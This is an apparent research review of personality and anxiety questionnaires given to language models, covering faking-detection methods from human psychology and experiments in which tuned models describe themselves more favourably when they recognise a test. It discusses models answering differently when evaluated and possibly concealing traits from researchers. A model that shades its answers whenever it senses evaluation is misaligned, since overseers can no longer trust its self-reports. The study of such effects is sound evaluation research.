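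Willingness to claim experience also varies between closely related models. On the main component, where scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3. Two models from the same developer could therefore get different anxiety scores because one is more willing to talk as if it had feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesize that post-training may have created this component by making models agreeable while discouraging them from presenting themselves as human. They doubt that developers aim for a particular score, because scores differ widely between models from the same company.

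### Tuned models with high neuroticism scores

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) found questionnaire scores that were far from uniformly low. Scores should be uniformly low if tuning had compressed anxiety and hostility too far for any test to measure. They gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and two from the Russian companies Yandex and Sber. Five of the questionnaires measure symptoms, mostly of anxiety and depression. The others cover general personality, the Dark Triad, hostility and styles of attachment to other people. Each model completed each questionnaire three times at each of several randomness settings.

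Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism in the Eysenck Personality Inventory, and Gemma 3 and Sber's GigaChat scored highest. Most also had raised scores on parts of the hostility questionnaire, especially suspicion, negativism and indirect hostility. The models' Big Five scores changed little from run to run, but their depression, anxiety and hostility scores varied a lot.

The measure of instability exaggerates some of this variation. Fedorinina and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the average, which produces very large percentages when the average is close to zero. For example, a model with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on a 21-point depression scale gets 200%. Some values above 200% did come from scales with very low averages, but others came from anxiety and depression scales where the averages were higher and the scores were not stuck at the bottom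 of the scale.

Eighteen of the 22 models also had high scores on the inventory's lie scale, which counts answers that seem too good to be true. Fedorinina and colleagues attribute this to training for safe and prosocial answers, but a model trained to give answers that make it look good would presumably deny being neurotic too. Agreement bias may partly explain the high neuroticism scores, since a "yes" to any of the inventory's 24 neuroticism questions raises the score, and a model that tends to answer "yes" would score high regardless of the trait. It wouldn't explain the lie scores, because "no" is the suspicious answer to most of the lie-scale questions. The Big Five questionnaire in the same study would be a better guide because its neuroticism scale is balanced, but the high scores the researchers highlight come from the Eysenck inventory.

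A more serious weakness is the prompt, which began "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire". This asks a model to portray a person, and the models often explained their answers as a simulation of a typical, balanced individual. Such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers, but here they match the instructions. The model also saw each whole questionnaire at once, so it could make its answers consistent. The researchers tested only in Russian and did not compare the scores with behaviour.

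In a smaller experiment, 15 volunteers completed the same questionnaires and also gave them to the chatbots they normally used. The chatbots scored lower than their users on anxiety and depression but higher on several scales for aggression and hostility. Even within this study, whether models appear anxious depends on the questionnaire and the comparison.

The results still count against the strongest version of the compression claim, because tuned models can score high in neuroticism on an ordinary questionnaire without being instructed to be neurotic. But the models were told they were human, so their scores are poor evidence of how anxious or hostile they are as assistants.

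### Do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

Han and colleagues found little connection between how models describe their personality and how they behave, but used questionnaires designed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' answers to questions designed for them would match their behavior more closely. The 300 items covered things models visibly do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing borderline requests. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. The answers grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to everyday requests on the same five qualities.

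Self-descriptions had almost no relation to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Poor ratings can't easily explain this, because three language models that judged the replies agreed with the people fairly well (0.51). People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with self-described guardedness was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models.

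A narrow range of scores may have weakened the correlation for deference. The models scored only from 1.01 to 1.98 on a five-point scale, so all the scores indicated disagreement with the description and differed mainly in degree. But scores for guardedness ran from 2.77 to 4.67, and that correlation was no better.

None of the five factors is anxiety or hostility. Two of the 12 topics that Contreras started from, dwelling on worst cases and apologising too much, come close to anxiety, but neither formed a factor of its own. The 25 models also completed a standard Big Five questionnaire, whose neuroticism scale had a respectable alpha of 0.80. Tuned models differed in their neuroticism scores, but the study did not check whether the scores matched anxious behaviour.

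Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried more specific questions. In people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a particular action, while a stated intention to perform the action correlates at about 0.47. The researchers therefore gave 11 models both a Big Five test and a questionnaire about a particular way of approaching the task, such as relying on one's own judgement. The four tasks, similar to those Han and colleagues had used, were a risk-taking card game and tests of giving in to disagreement, confidence in factual answers and social bias.

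When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40 across three tasks, while the most predictive Big Five trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on those tasks. The average leaves out the social bias test, where models that said they intended to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers. The table shows the results when the researchers moved the specific questions to a separate conversation.

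| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to disagreement | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The questionnaire evidently influenced whether models gave in to disagreement. After answering questions about relying on their own judgement, models almost never gave in, with 99.7% of results at the floor. In separate conversations, some of the same models gave in 75 to 100% of the time. An auditor who tested them only after the questionnaire might have concluded that training had removed the tendency.

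### Were the scores too bunched to predict anything?

Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether a floor or ceiling effect could explain why the Big Five scores predicted so little. In the main experiment, no Big Five score came within 0.5% of the end of a scale. The 11 models also differed consistently from one another, and differences between models accounted for 24 to 52% of the variance in Big Five scores. When the researchers gave the models 30 personas, the neuroticism scale had an average alpha of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 reported for people. With these personas, nearly half of the openness scores reached the ceiling, but far fewer neuroticism scores did.

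These checks rule out bunching at the ends of the scale but not a narrow range in the middle, and the Big Five scores covered only 17 to 62% of the possible range. The correlations also compared answers from the same model under different randomness settings, seeds and generic system prompts. These changes may hardly affect a model's neuroticism, in which case most of the variation is noise and can't predict anything. The near-zero correlations therefore show that small fluctuations in a model's self-description do not track its behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about whether a more neurotic model behaves differently from a less neurotic one.

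The one positive result on that question was that models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as more neurotic people are expected to do (standardised coefficient 0.63, p = .003). This needs replication, because the study tested eight combinations of trait and task on only 11 models. One of the other combinations was also significant, but in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. Caution in a card game is also quite different from anxiety in conversation.

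### Which earlier findings hold up

These objections apply especially to Shao and colleagues' report that nine deployed models are more emotionally stable than people. In the standard 50-item test with the same five scales, eight of the ten emotional stability items describe distress or irritability. Each point that a model's answers shift towards disagreement would therefore raise its emotional stability score by 0.6 points. A model that denies having moods would also score well.

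Han and colleagues found lower neuroticism after tuning. This is probably a real change in how models describe themselves, but the tuned models may be describing a different character. A base model that continues the text of a questionnaire may answer like the people who wrote its training data. A tuned model usually answers as an AI assistant, which has reason to deny being moody whether or not it is calm. The comparison would be more informative if both versions had also answered as the same human character.

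Lee and colleagues' test has models choose between actions, so a model doesn't need to claim any feelings and can't simply agree with everything. Those two objections therefore apply less to their finding that instruction tuning sharply lowered psychopathy, but the finding may still reflect an ability to recognise the more respectable choice. The question format also matters. When Contreras measured the same topics with statements and with short scenarios, the models' rankings on the two versions were unrelated.

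The studies that measured behaviour directly are the least affected. Soligo and colleagues rated what models wrote after repeated rejection, so their finding that post-training made Gemma more prone to visible distress doesn't depend on self-descriptions. Gemma 3 also had one of the highest neuroticism scores in Fedorinina and colleagues' study, but this does little to validate the questionnaire. Nearly all of their 22 models scored high, yet models outside Google's families showed almost no distress when Soligo and colleagues provoked them.

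## How psychologists detect faking

A balanced questionnaire cancels out a habit of agreeing with everything, but a respondent can still choose flattering answers. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in job applicants, who have an obvious reason to look calm and diligent. They define faking as deliberate distortion and distinguish it from self-deception, in which people sincerely believe an overly favourable description of themselves. Applicants usually fake good. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021), faking bad is more common in legal and clinical settings, where appearing ill can bring benefits.

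### What faking does to scores

Faking most reliably shifts the average score. Researchers estimate the shift by telling volunteers to fake, or by comparing applicants with people who have nothing at stake. Martínez and Salgado summarise Viswesvaran and Ones's 1999 meta-analysis of instructed faking. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a newer estimate for ordinary rating scales. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combines 33 studies of real applicants.

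| Comparison | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Instructed faking, different people (Viswesvaran and Ones) | 0.50 |
| Instructed faking, same people (Viswesvaran and Ones) | 0.70 |
| Honest and faked rating scales (Speer and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| The same, for traits desirable in the context (Speer and colleagues) | 0.99 |
| Applicants and non-applicants: conscientiousness (Birkeland and colleagues) | 0.45 |
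| Emotional stability | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 |

The applicants' shifts are smaller, probably in part because many applicants don't fake. Comparing applicants with current employees can also hide some faking, since employees who were hired for being conscientious will score high even when they answer honestly. The order of the traits changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants distort their answers on whichever traits they think the job requires.

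Han and colleagues' results implied that neuroticism was about 0.9 standard deviations lower in tuned models than in base models. People can produce a shift of that size just by trying to look good. The two shifts aren't strictly comparable, because the first is measured against variation between models and the second against variation between people, but the size of the drop can't rule out faking.

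Scores also bunch together at the desirable end. In *Testing personality in student selection*, 448 people completed a Big Five questionnaire once when little depended on it and once when a lot did. On a five-point scale, average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97, and the standard deviation fell from 0.67 to 0.60, or about 10%. The standard deviations of the other four traits fell too. But scores can't go above five, so the rise in average emotional stability also lowers its largest possible standard deviation by about 10%. This ceiling alone could explain the narrower spread for that trait.

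*Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports that scores from high-stakes and low-stakes tests usually correlate less than scores from two ordinary tests do, which suggests that faking changes how people rank. Faking would leave the ranking intact if it shifted everyone's score by the same amount and the scale had no ceiling. When an employer selects only a few applicants, most of them may be people who faked.

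Correlations between traits tend to rise when people fake, because a person who exaggerates one virtue usually exaggerates others. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.30, and faking adds the same amount to both of a person's scores. If that amount has a variance of 0.5 across people and is unrelated to the traits, the correlation becomes (0.30 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.53. In data cited by Seitz, the Big Five traits correlated with each other at 0.52 to 0.81 in a group of job applicants, compared with 0.17 to 0.43 in research settings.

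Unlike faking, range restriction normally weakens correlations, so strong correlations between the favourable traits of tuned models might suggest faking. They could also arise without faking if training made some models calmer, kinder and more diligent than others.

### Lie scales

The oldest way to detect faking is to add questions about virtues that almost nobody has and faults that almost everybody has. Someone who agrees with "I have never lied to anybody" and denies making silly mistakes scores high on these questions, which form a lie scale or impression-management scale. Test designers assume that they are probably also exaggerating on the rest of the test.

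The main objection to lie scales is that some people really are unusually honest and careful. Salgado (2005), in *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings*, describes the paradox that a conscientious, stable and cooperative person will look like a liar. Lie-scale scores correlate moderately to strongly with the Big Five, so subtracting them from personality scores removes real differences between people along with any faking. According to Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a test publisher's guide, such corrections often fail to improve predictions of job performance and sometimes make them worse.

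The scales may not identify the people who fake. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* (Röhner, Thoss and Uziel, 2024) cites several direct tests that found no relation between impression-management scores and faking. Even a moderately accurate scale would flag many honest people. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are faking, and the scale flags 60% of the fakers and 20% of the others. It will flag 18 fakers and 14 honest applicants, so 44% of the people it flags will be honest.

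Lie scales are even harder to interpret for language models, because a claim that is implausible from a person, such as never having stolen anything or been late for work, may be true of a model. The high lie scores that Fedorinina and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence of faking, although their prompt told the models to answer as humans.

### Honest and faked answers from the same person

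A more direct approach is to test the same person twice, with different stakes. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which real applicants also took the test in a low-stakes setting. Their scores were moderately more favourable and slightly less spread out when the job was at stake. The difference was larger in studies where applicants took the high-stakes test first.

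This method works better for groups than for individuals. In the student study, emotional stability scores rose by 0.49 points on average. But the scale's reliability was only about 0.71, so measurement error alone would give individual changes a standard deviation of roughly 0.48. A student's score would have to rise by about 0.94 points, nearly twice the average, before we could be reasonably confident that the change wasn't due to chance.

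The published figures imply that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.53, only slightly more than measurement error alone would produce. Most students may therefore have raised their scores by similar amounts. Other studies found clearer differences between people. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that retested job applicants anonymously and found that 30 to 50% had significantly inflated their original scores.

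The comparison also depends on the low-stakes answers being honest and on nothing else having changed. An applicant may describe how they behave at work and later, in an anonymous survey, how they behave at home, and both answers could be accurate. Tuned models pose a similar problem because a model may answer as an assistant in one prompt and as an ordinary person in another.

### Item response models

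Meyer and colleagues separated a trait from agreement bias by using items worded in opposite directions. Item response models can separate a trait from faking in a similar way, provided that the most attractive answer isn't always the one that shows the most of a good trait. Seitz and colleagues use a model in which the probability of choosing answer $k$ to item $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(a_i k\,\theta + b_i d_{ik}\,\eta + c_{ik}\right)$$

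Here $\theta$ is the person's trait level and $\eta$ is their tendency to fake. The term $d_{ik}$ is how desirable other people consider that answer, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights of the trait and of faking on the item, and $c_{ik}$ is the general popularity of the answer. (This version leaves out habits such as a preference for extreme answers.)

The most desirable answer isn't always the one that shows the most of a trait. Seitz describes a study in which 63 people rated how desirable possible answers would be in an application for a bank apprenticeship. Strong agreement with being known as a perfectionist was less desirable than moderate agreement. The midpoint was the most desirable answer to a statement about preferring new ideas to tried and tested ones. An applicant who strongly agrees with both statements is therefore more likely to be describing a real trait than someone who picks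 the most desirable answer each time.

If desirability rises evenly with every step of the scale, we can replace $d_{ik}$ with $k$. The exponent becomes $k(a_i\theta + b_i\eta) + c_{ik}$, and in a test of one trait the answers no longer hold enough information to separate the trait from faking. This problem is common. In two sets of personality items that Seitz and colleagues discuss, desirability generally rose with the trait for 87.5% and 94.5% of the items. The problem is probably worse for hostility or callousness, because on most questions about them, the less of the trait an answer shows, the more desirable it is.

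In simulations, adding the faking term generally brought the estimated traits and their correlations closer to the true values, especially when faking was strong. But the model measures faking only relative to the sample, so a score of zero on $\eta$ means average faking, not none. If everyone fakes equally, $c_{ik}$ absorbs the whole effect. In a set of tuned language models that had all learned the same flattering answers, none would therefore stand out as faking.

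Simpler statistical models have their own problems. One common approach treats whatever all the scales share as a general faking factor. Since the Big Five traits are correlated even when people answer honestly, that factor also includes real personality. Another sorts respondents into groups by their answer patterns. Researchers may label these groups "honest" and "faking" even if the groups differ in something else, such as how often they choose extreme answers.

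### Answer patterns, response times and observers

With machine learning, researchers do not have to specify in advance what faking looks like. They collect honest and faked answers, then train an algorithm to find the items on which the two sets differ. This method can detect patterns that a total score hides, because people often fake on some items and answer others normally. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel report that earlier studies detected faking this way with high accuracy, but that no available method avoids misclassification.

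An algorithm trained on one type of faking may fail on another. In *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) analysed 533 descriptions of how people had faked high or low scores. They identified 22 general behaviours and 13 more specific ones, including playing a role and trying to avoid detection. People combined these in different ways, and some behaviours depended on whether they were faking high or low. All of them were following instructions in an imagined hiring scenario, so real applicants may behave differently.

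Response times might reveal whether someone changed an honest answer before giving it, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Working out an honest answer and then improving it should take longer than answering honestly, whereas choosing the attractive answer without self-examination might be faster. Röhner and colleagues cite evidence both for and against response times as a detection method. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) presents a newer model that combines response times with the answers and allows for a person switching between strategies during the questionnaire.

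Psychologists can also ask friends or colleagues to rate the person. If someone describes themselves as calm but several colleagues regularly see them lose their temper, the self-description is doubtful. This method works less well for private worry than for open hostility, and friends may rate too generously. It also fails when people keep up the same image everywhere, because observers will confirm it.

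### Forced choice

Test designers can also make faking harder instead of detecting it. In a forced-choice test, respondents rank statements that are about equally attractive, such as "I stay calm under pressure" and "I finish what I start", so they can't claim every virtue to the same degree.

This helps, but estimates of how much vary. Speer and colleagues found that instructed or motivated faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for matching rating scales. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), another meta-analysis, puts the overall inflation of forced-choice scores at only 0.06. The two combined different studies, and only Speer and colleagues restricted theirs to tests with matching versions in both formats, which makes their comparison fairer.

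Simple scoring of the rankings creates a separate problem, because the scores show only how a person's traits compare with each other. Suppose a test has 20 blocks, each with one statement about calmness, one about kindness and one about diligence. The statement a person ranks first earns two points for its trait, the next earns one and the last earns none, so everyone's three scores add up to 60. A person who is extremely calm, very kind and fairly diligent can get the same scores as someone who is low on all three but has them in the same order.

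Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a person's traits with one another and not with other people's. They also distort correlations. Because the total never varies, a higher score on one trait has to come at the expense of the others. If $D$ traits have equal variances, the average correlation between them must be

$$-\frac{1}{D-1}$$

For three traits that is −0.50, and for five it is −0.25, even if the real traits are positively correlated. In practice, tests vary in how strongly they impose this dependence. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, found that correlations between forced-choice scores were meaningfully lower than those between matching rating scales, but the size of the difference varied considerably.

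Ipsative scores could easily miss the effect of preference tuning. If training made a model calmer, kinder and more diligent by equal amounts, the ranking of its traits might not change.

A better scoring method, Thurstonian item response theory, assumes that each statement has a hidden value for the person, which depends on their level of the relevant trait plus some chance variation, and that they pick the statement with the higher value. If both statements describe virtues and depend equally on their traits, raising both traits by the same amount still leaves the choice unchanged. Pairing "I stay calm under pressure" with "I leave things unfinished" solves this, because someone who is calmer and more diligent will pick the first statement more often, but it also makes the flattering answer obvious. Seitz describes this conflict as a major challenge for test designers, and adds that forced-choice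 tests are often too unreliable for decisions about individuals.

### Is there an honest answer?

All these methods assume that a respondent has an honest answer that may differ from the one they give. Psychologists use lie scales and statistical models to infer the difference, repeated testing to observe it, and forced choice to prevent it.

Psychologists disagree about this assumption even for people. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) distinguishes lying and exaggeration from "reactive responding", which means picking whatever the employer seems to want without considering whether it is true. It also describes a theory that people always present an image, so there is no real self for an answer to misrepresent. The theory's supporters point to rejected applicants who scored almost the same when they retook the test six months later. But those people were applying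 for a job both times, so they could have faked equally each time.

Reactive responding seems the closest human parallel to a tuned model that has learned which answers look good. The comparison is meaningful even if the model has no accurate, private self-description that it decides to withhold, because we can still ask whether its answers match its stable tendencies in other situations.

### Faking or real change in a tuned model

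If a tuned model is only faking, the disfavoured trait should reappear when the incentive to look good changes, but not if training changed the model's disposition. Unlike a job applicant, a model usually has nothing to gain from a good score during the test. It has learned to respond to cues because training rewarded certain answers. Researchers would therefore have to vary those cues, such as whether the prompt looks like a personality test and what the model is told will happen to its answers.

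The new prompt must not be an instruction to show the trait. A calm person can pretend to be anxious, so a high anxiety score from a model told to fake bad shows that the model can portray anxiety, not that it was hiding any. Such an instruction measures the range of scores the model can reach.

In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 3.0 for hostility on a five-point scale, and its tuned copy scores 1.5. Researchers then repeat the questions in a form that doesn't look like a test and have judges rate the model's replies to provocation on the same scale.

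| Effect of tuning | Obvious test | Disguised questions | Replies to provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers on tests only | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Flattering self-descriptions everywhere | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Changed disposition | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The disguised questions alone would miss a model that always describes itself favourably, so researchers also need to measure behaviour. The results can be mixed, since training may have reduced the model's hostility a little and its reported hostility a lot.

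Testing the same respondent under different conditions works better with models than with people. Each conversation can start without memory of the last, which removes the effect of test order. Researchers can also repeat a test a hundred times and average the results, which cuts random error to a tenth. Observer ratings also work well with models because judges can read complete conversations, though they see only the situations someone thought to create.

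Item response models and forced choice can show that some language models give more flattering answers than others, but they may miss a shift that all the language models share. Including base models in the sample would help, if they can answer the questions coherently. A machine-learning detector trained on people's faked answers would have to be retrained on examples of honest and concealed answers from language models. Researchers could perhaps produce these examples by training some models to hide a known trait.

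Findings about human response times don't carry over to language models. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not its answer is accurate, and delays depend mostly on the hardware and the length of the text. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning could be longer because the question was difficult or because it included reasoning about how the model should present itself. But researchers would have to establish from scratch how length relates to faking in models.

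No behavioural method can identify a model that conceals a trait in every situation researchers create. Its answers and conversations would match those of a model whose disposition had changed. Only its internal activations or its response to further training might show a difference.

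## Faking experiments on language models

Researchers can vary a model's incentive to look good by changing the text around a question but not the question itself. In such experiments, tuned models described themselves more favourably when they could recognise a personality test or were prompted to make a good impression, and far less favourably when prompted to seem ruthless. All the experiments used finished models, so they show how easily those models' answers change but not how much preference tuning altered the answers.

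### Recognising a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known experiment, on eight models that are now very old. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items it saw at once, from 1 to 20. Each batch started a new session, so the model couldn't see items from earlier batches. The batch size affected how easily a model could recognize the personality test, which is obvious from twenty questions about habits and moods but not from a single question about worrying.

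GPT-4's scores on all five traits became more desirable when it saw twenty items at a time:

| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations. For neuroticism, the shift was about two and a half times the difference between job applicants and other people in Birkeland and colleagues' meta-analysis. The other models moved in the same direction. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

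To check whether the models recognised the test, the researchers showed them five randomly chosen items and asked where the questions came from. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Recognition doesn't fully explain the size of the shift. The two Claude 3 models shifted by only 0.62 and 0.29 standard deviations, and one of them shifted less than GPT-3.5, which recognised the survey less often.

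In a more direct test, GPT-4 was told that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers then became more flattering even when it saw only one item, by about as much as when it saw five items without being told. The effect therefore does not require a longer prompt.

### Reverse wording and paraphrase

Seeing more items might also make a model more likely to agree with statements regardless of their content. Salecha and colleagues tested this with two rewritten versions of the questionnaire. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points when every item was forward-worded and by 0.37 points when every item was reverse-worded with a negation.

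Extra agreement would push these two versions in opposite directions by the same amount, so it cancels out in their average of about 0.57 points. On this estimate, agreement bias could explain part of the shift but not most of it. The estimate is rough. If agreement bias were the only difference between the versions, the shift for the original mix of items should have fallen between the other two, but it was higher than both, at about 0.8 points. Perhaps GPT-4 handled the negated sentences less well, or they sounded less like a standard test.

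The researchers also paraphrased the items by hand and found a similar shift, so GPT-4 was not just repeating answers it had memorised for the exact wording. Changing the order of the questions or the randomness setting made little difference.

It is less clear that the single-item answers were honest. All five averages were between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3. Without context, a model may give a middle answer because it has no basis for describing itself. Telling it that the question is from a personality survey suggests both that it should answer as someone with a personality and that someone will evaluate the answer. The shift could therefore be from a non-committal answer to a flattering one, rather than from an honest answer to a false one.

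Salecha and colleagues told Stanford HAI in an interview that they suspected the training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, although nobody had taught the models how to answer a personality survey. That seems plausible, since Kundu and colleagues' preference model favoured denials of Dark Triad traits that its training had not covered. But Salecha and colleagues did not vary the training, and they call for research on the role of preference tuning.

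### Anxiety questions, alone and together

Clinical questionnaires give similar results. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) gave four OpenAI models four screening tests and told the models to imagine being a random member of the public. One test, the GAD-7, asks about seven symptoms of anxiety and has a maximum score of 21. The table shows average scores over 100 runs.

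| Model | Each item alone | All items together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 |

Depression scores fell in the same way, and scores on a lifestyle questionnaire became healthier. In total, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and test shifted significantly in the desirable direction. Both exceptions were on a test of alcohol use, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when it was given all the items.

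The absolute scores matter as much as the shifts. In a large German survey, men averaged 2.7 on the GAD-7 and women 3.2, so even the more flattering answers described people with far more anxiety than average. If tuning had compressed anxiety beyond what any questionnaire could detect, these models should not have scored this high without being told to be anxious. However, they were answering as imaginary people, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would answer as assistants.

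Some of the high scores may come from a preference for middle answers. Always choosing the middle of the scale would give an average of 10.5, and the single-item scores were only 2.5 to 5.3 points above that. O'Malley points out that this can't explain the alcohol results, where the GPT-4o models answered near the bottom of the scale. Seeing all the items together may also push a model towards a more clinical style, whether or not it expects an evaluation. A future experiment could separate these explanations by surrounding each item with neutral questions, so that the prompt stays the same length while the test becomes harder to recognise.

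### Asking for a good impression

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) wrote descriptions of 50 people with known Big Five levels and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as each person. The prompts stated the goal explicitly, with one telling the respondent to be as honest as possible and the other asking for "a really good impression".

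The models first rated 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. They then saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which statement in each pair fitted better and by how much. The researchers scored both formats with item response models, using the Thurstonian method for the pairs.

With the rating scale, the instruction to look good produced consistently large shifts in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With forced choice, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models' scores still shifted noticeably.

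The pairs were hard to fake because the two statements in each were almost equally attractive. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and an optimisation program paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. For example, it paired "Often feel blue" with "Don't put my mind on the task at hand". On a separate sample of 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

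Okada and colleagues describe the rating-scale shifts as similar in size to those of people told to fake. That comparison is difficult because they divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shift across personas, so a modest shift can produce a large effect if it is consistent. Suppose every persona's neuroticism falls by about half a point, and the falls have a standard deviation of 0.25. The effect is then 2.0, even if the personas' scores have a standard deviation of 1, which would make the fall only half a standard deviation.

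### The cost of forced choice

A test can resist faking because it measures very little. Okada and colleagues therefore checked whether the honest scores still matched the personas' intended trait levels. The correlation was usually lower with forced choice than with rating scales, though for most models it stayed at 0.50 or above, which the researchers treat as acceptable. At 0.50, the intended levels explain only a quarter of the variation in scores.

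Part of this loss may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements make only 30 pairs. If the whole loss were random error, doubling the number of pairs would raise a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.63, by the standard formula for lengthening a test.

The small shifts are also weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. Nearly all the pairs contain either two flattering statements or two unflattering ones, so a model that faked an equal improvement on every trait would hardly change its choices. The scoring model can still detect a little of an overall improvement, because some statements reflect their trait more strongly than others.

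### Results for neuroticism

All nine models gave less neurotic ratings when one sentence in the prompt asked them to make a good impression. They were playing the same 50 people with and without that sentence, and some of those people were described as very anxious.

Forced choice generally made the shifts much smaller, perhaps because looking better on one trait can mean looking worse on another. Among the pairs that include neuroticism statements, "Worry about things" appears with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", and "Remain calm under pressure" appears with "Respect others". To look calmer on the second pair, a persona has to look less respectful.

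The experiment shows that a rating scale can't distinguish a calm respondent from an anxious one who has been told to look good. It doesn't show that the models' default neuroticism scores are false. The honest prompt asked for an accurate portrayal of a written description, but an assistant answering as itself has no such description to match.

### Describing a reason to look bad

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested both faking good and faking bad on the Dark Triad. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about 1,000 TRAIT scenarios for each trait. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chose an action typical of someone high in the trait. In the baseline condition, the prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Machiavellianism scores were highest in this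 condition, and most psychopathy scores were close to zero.

The other prompts described a situation with something at stake but did not say how to answer:

| Intended effect | Job setting | Legal setting |
|---|---|---|
| Looking good | Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Review of readiness to return to society |
| Looking bad | Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees | Assessment that could lead to treatment instead of harsh custody |

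The prompts meant to encourage good impressions mostly worked, especially in the job setting. There, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all scored lower on psychopathy, although some were already near the minimum. Mistral Large 3, which started with a relatively high psychopathy score, scored much lower in both settings. The changes were smaller in the legal setting, and psychopathy scores rose for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3.

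The prompts meant to encourage bad impressions had weaker and less consistent effects. In the job setting, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, while results in the legal setting were mixed. Many models' psychopathy scores barely changed in these conditions, and some fell.

This could mean that training makes models reluctant to look bad, but the prompts were also ambiguous. Someone who wants to lead a painful restructuring might try to look tough, or might try to look humane because the job involves hurting people. Popa and colleagues accept this ambiguity, so they ran a second experiment with explicit instructions.

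### Explicit instructions to look bad

In the job setting, the new prompt told the model to project "a ruthless strategic profile". Machiavellianism and narcissism scores then rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models, which means these models chose the high-trait action in more than 70% of scenarios. Some scores came close to 100%. Psychopathy also rose sharply in several models, but the increases varied more.

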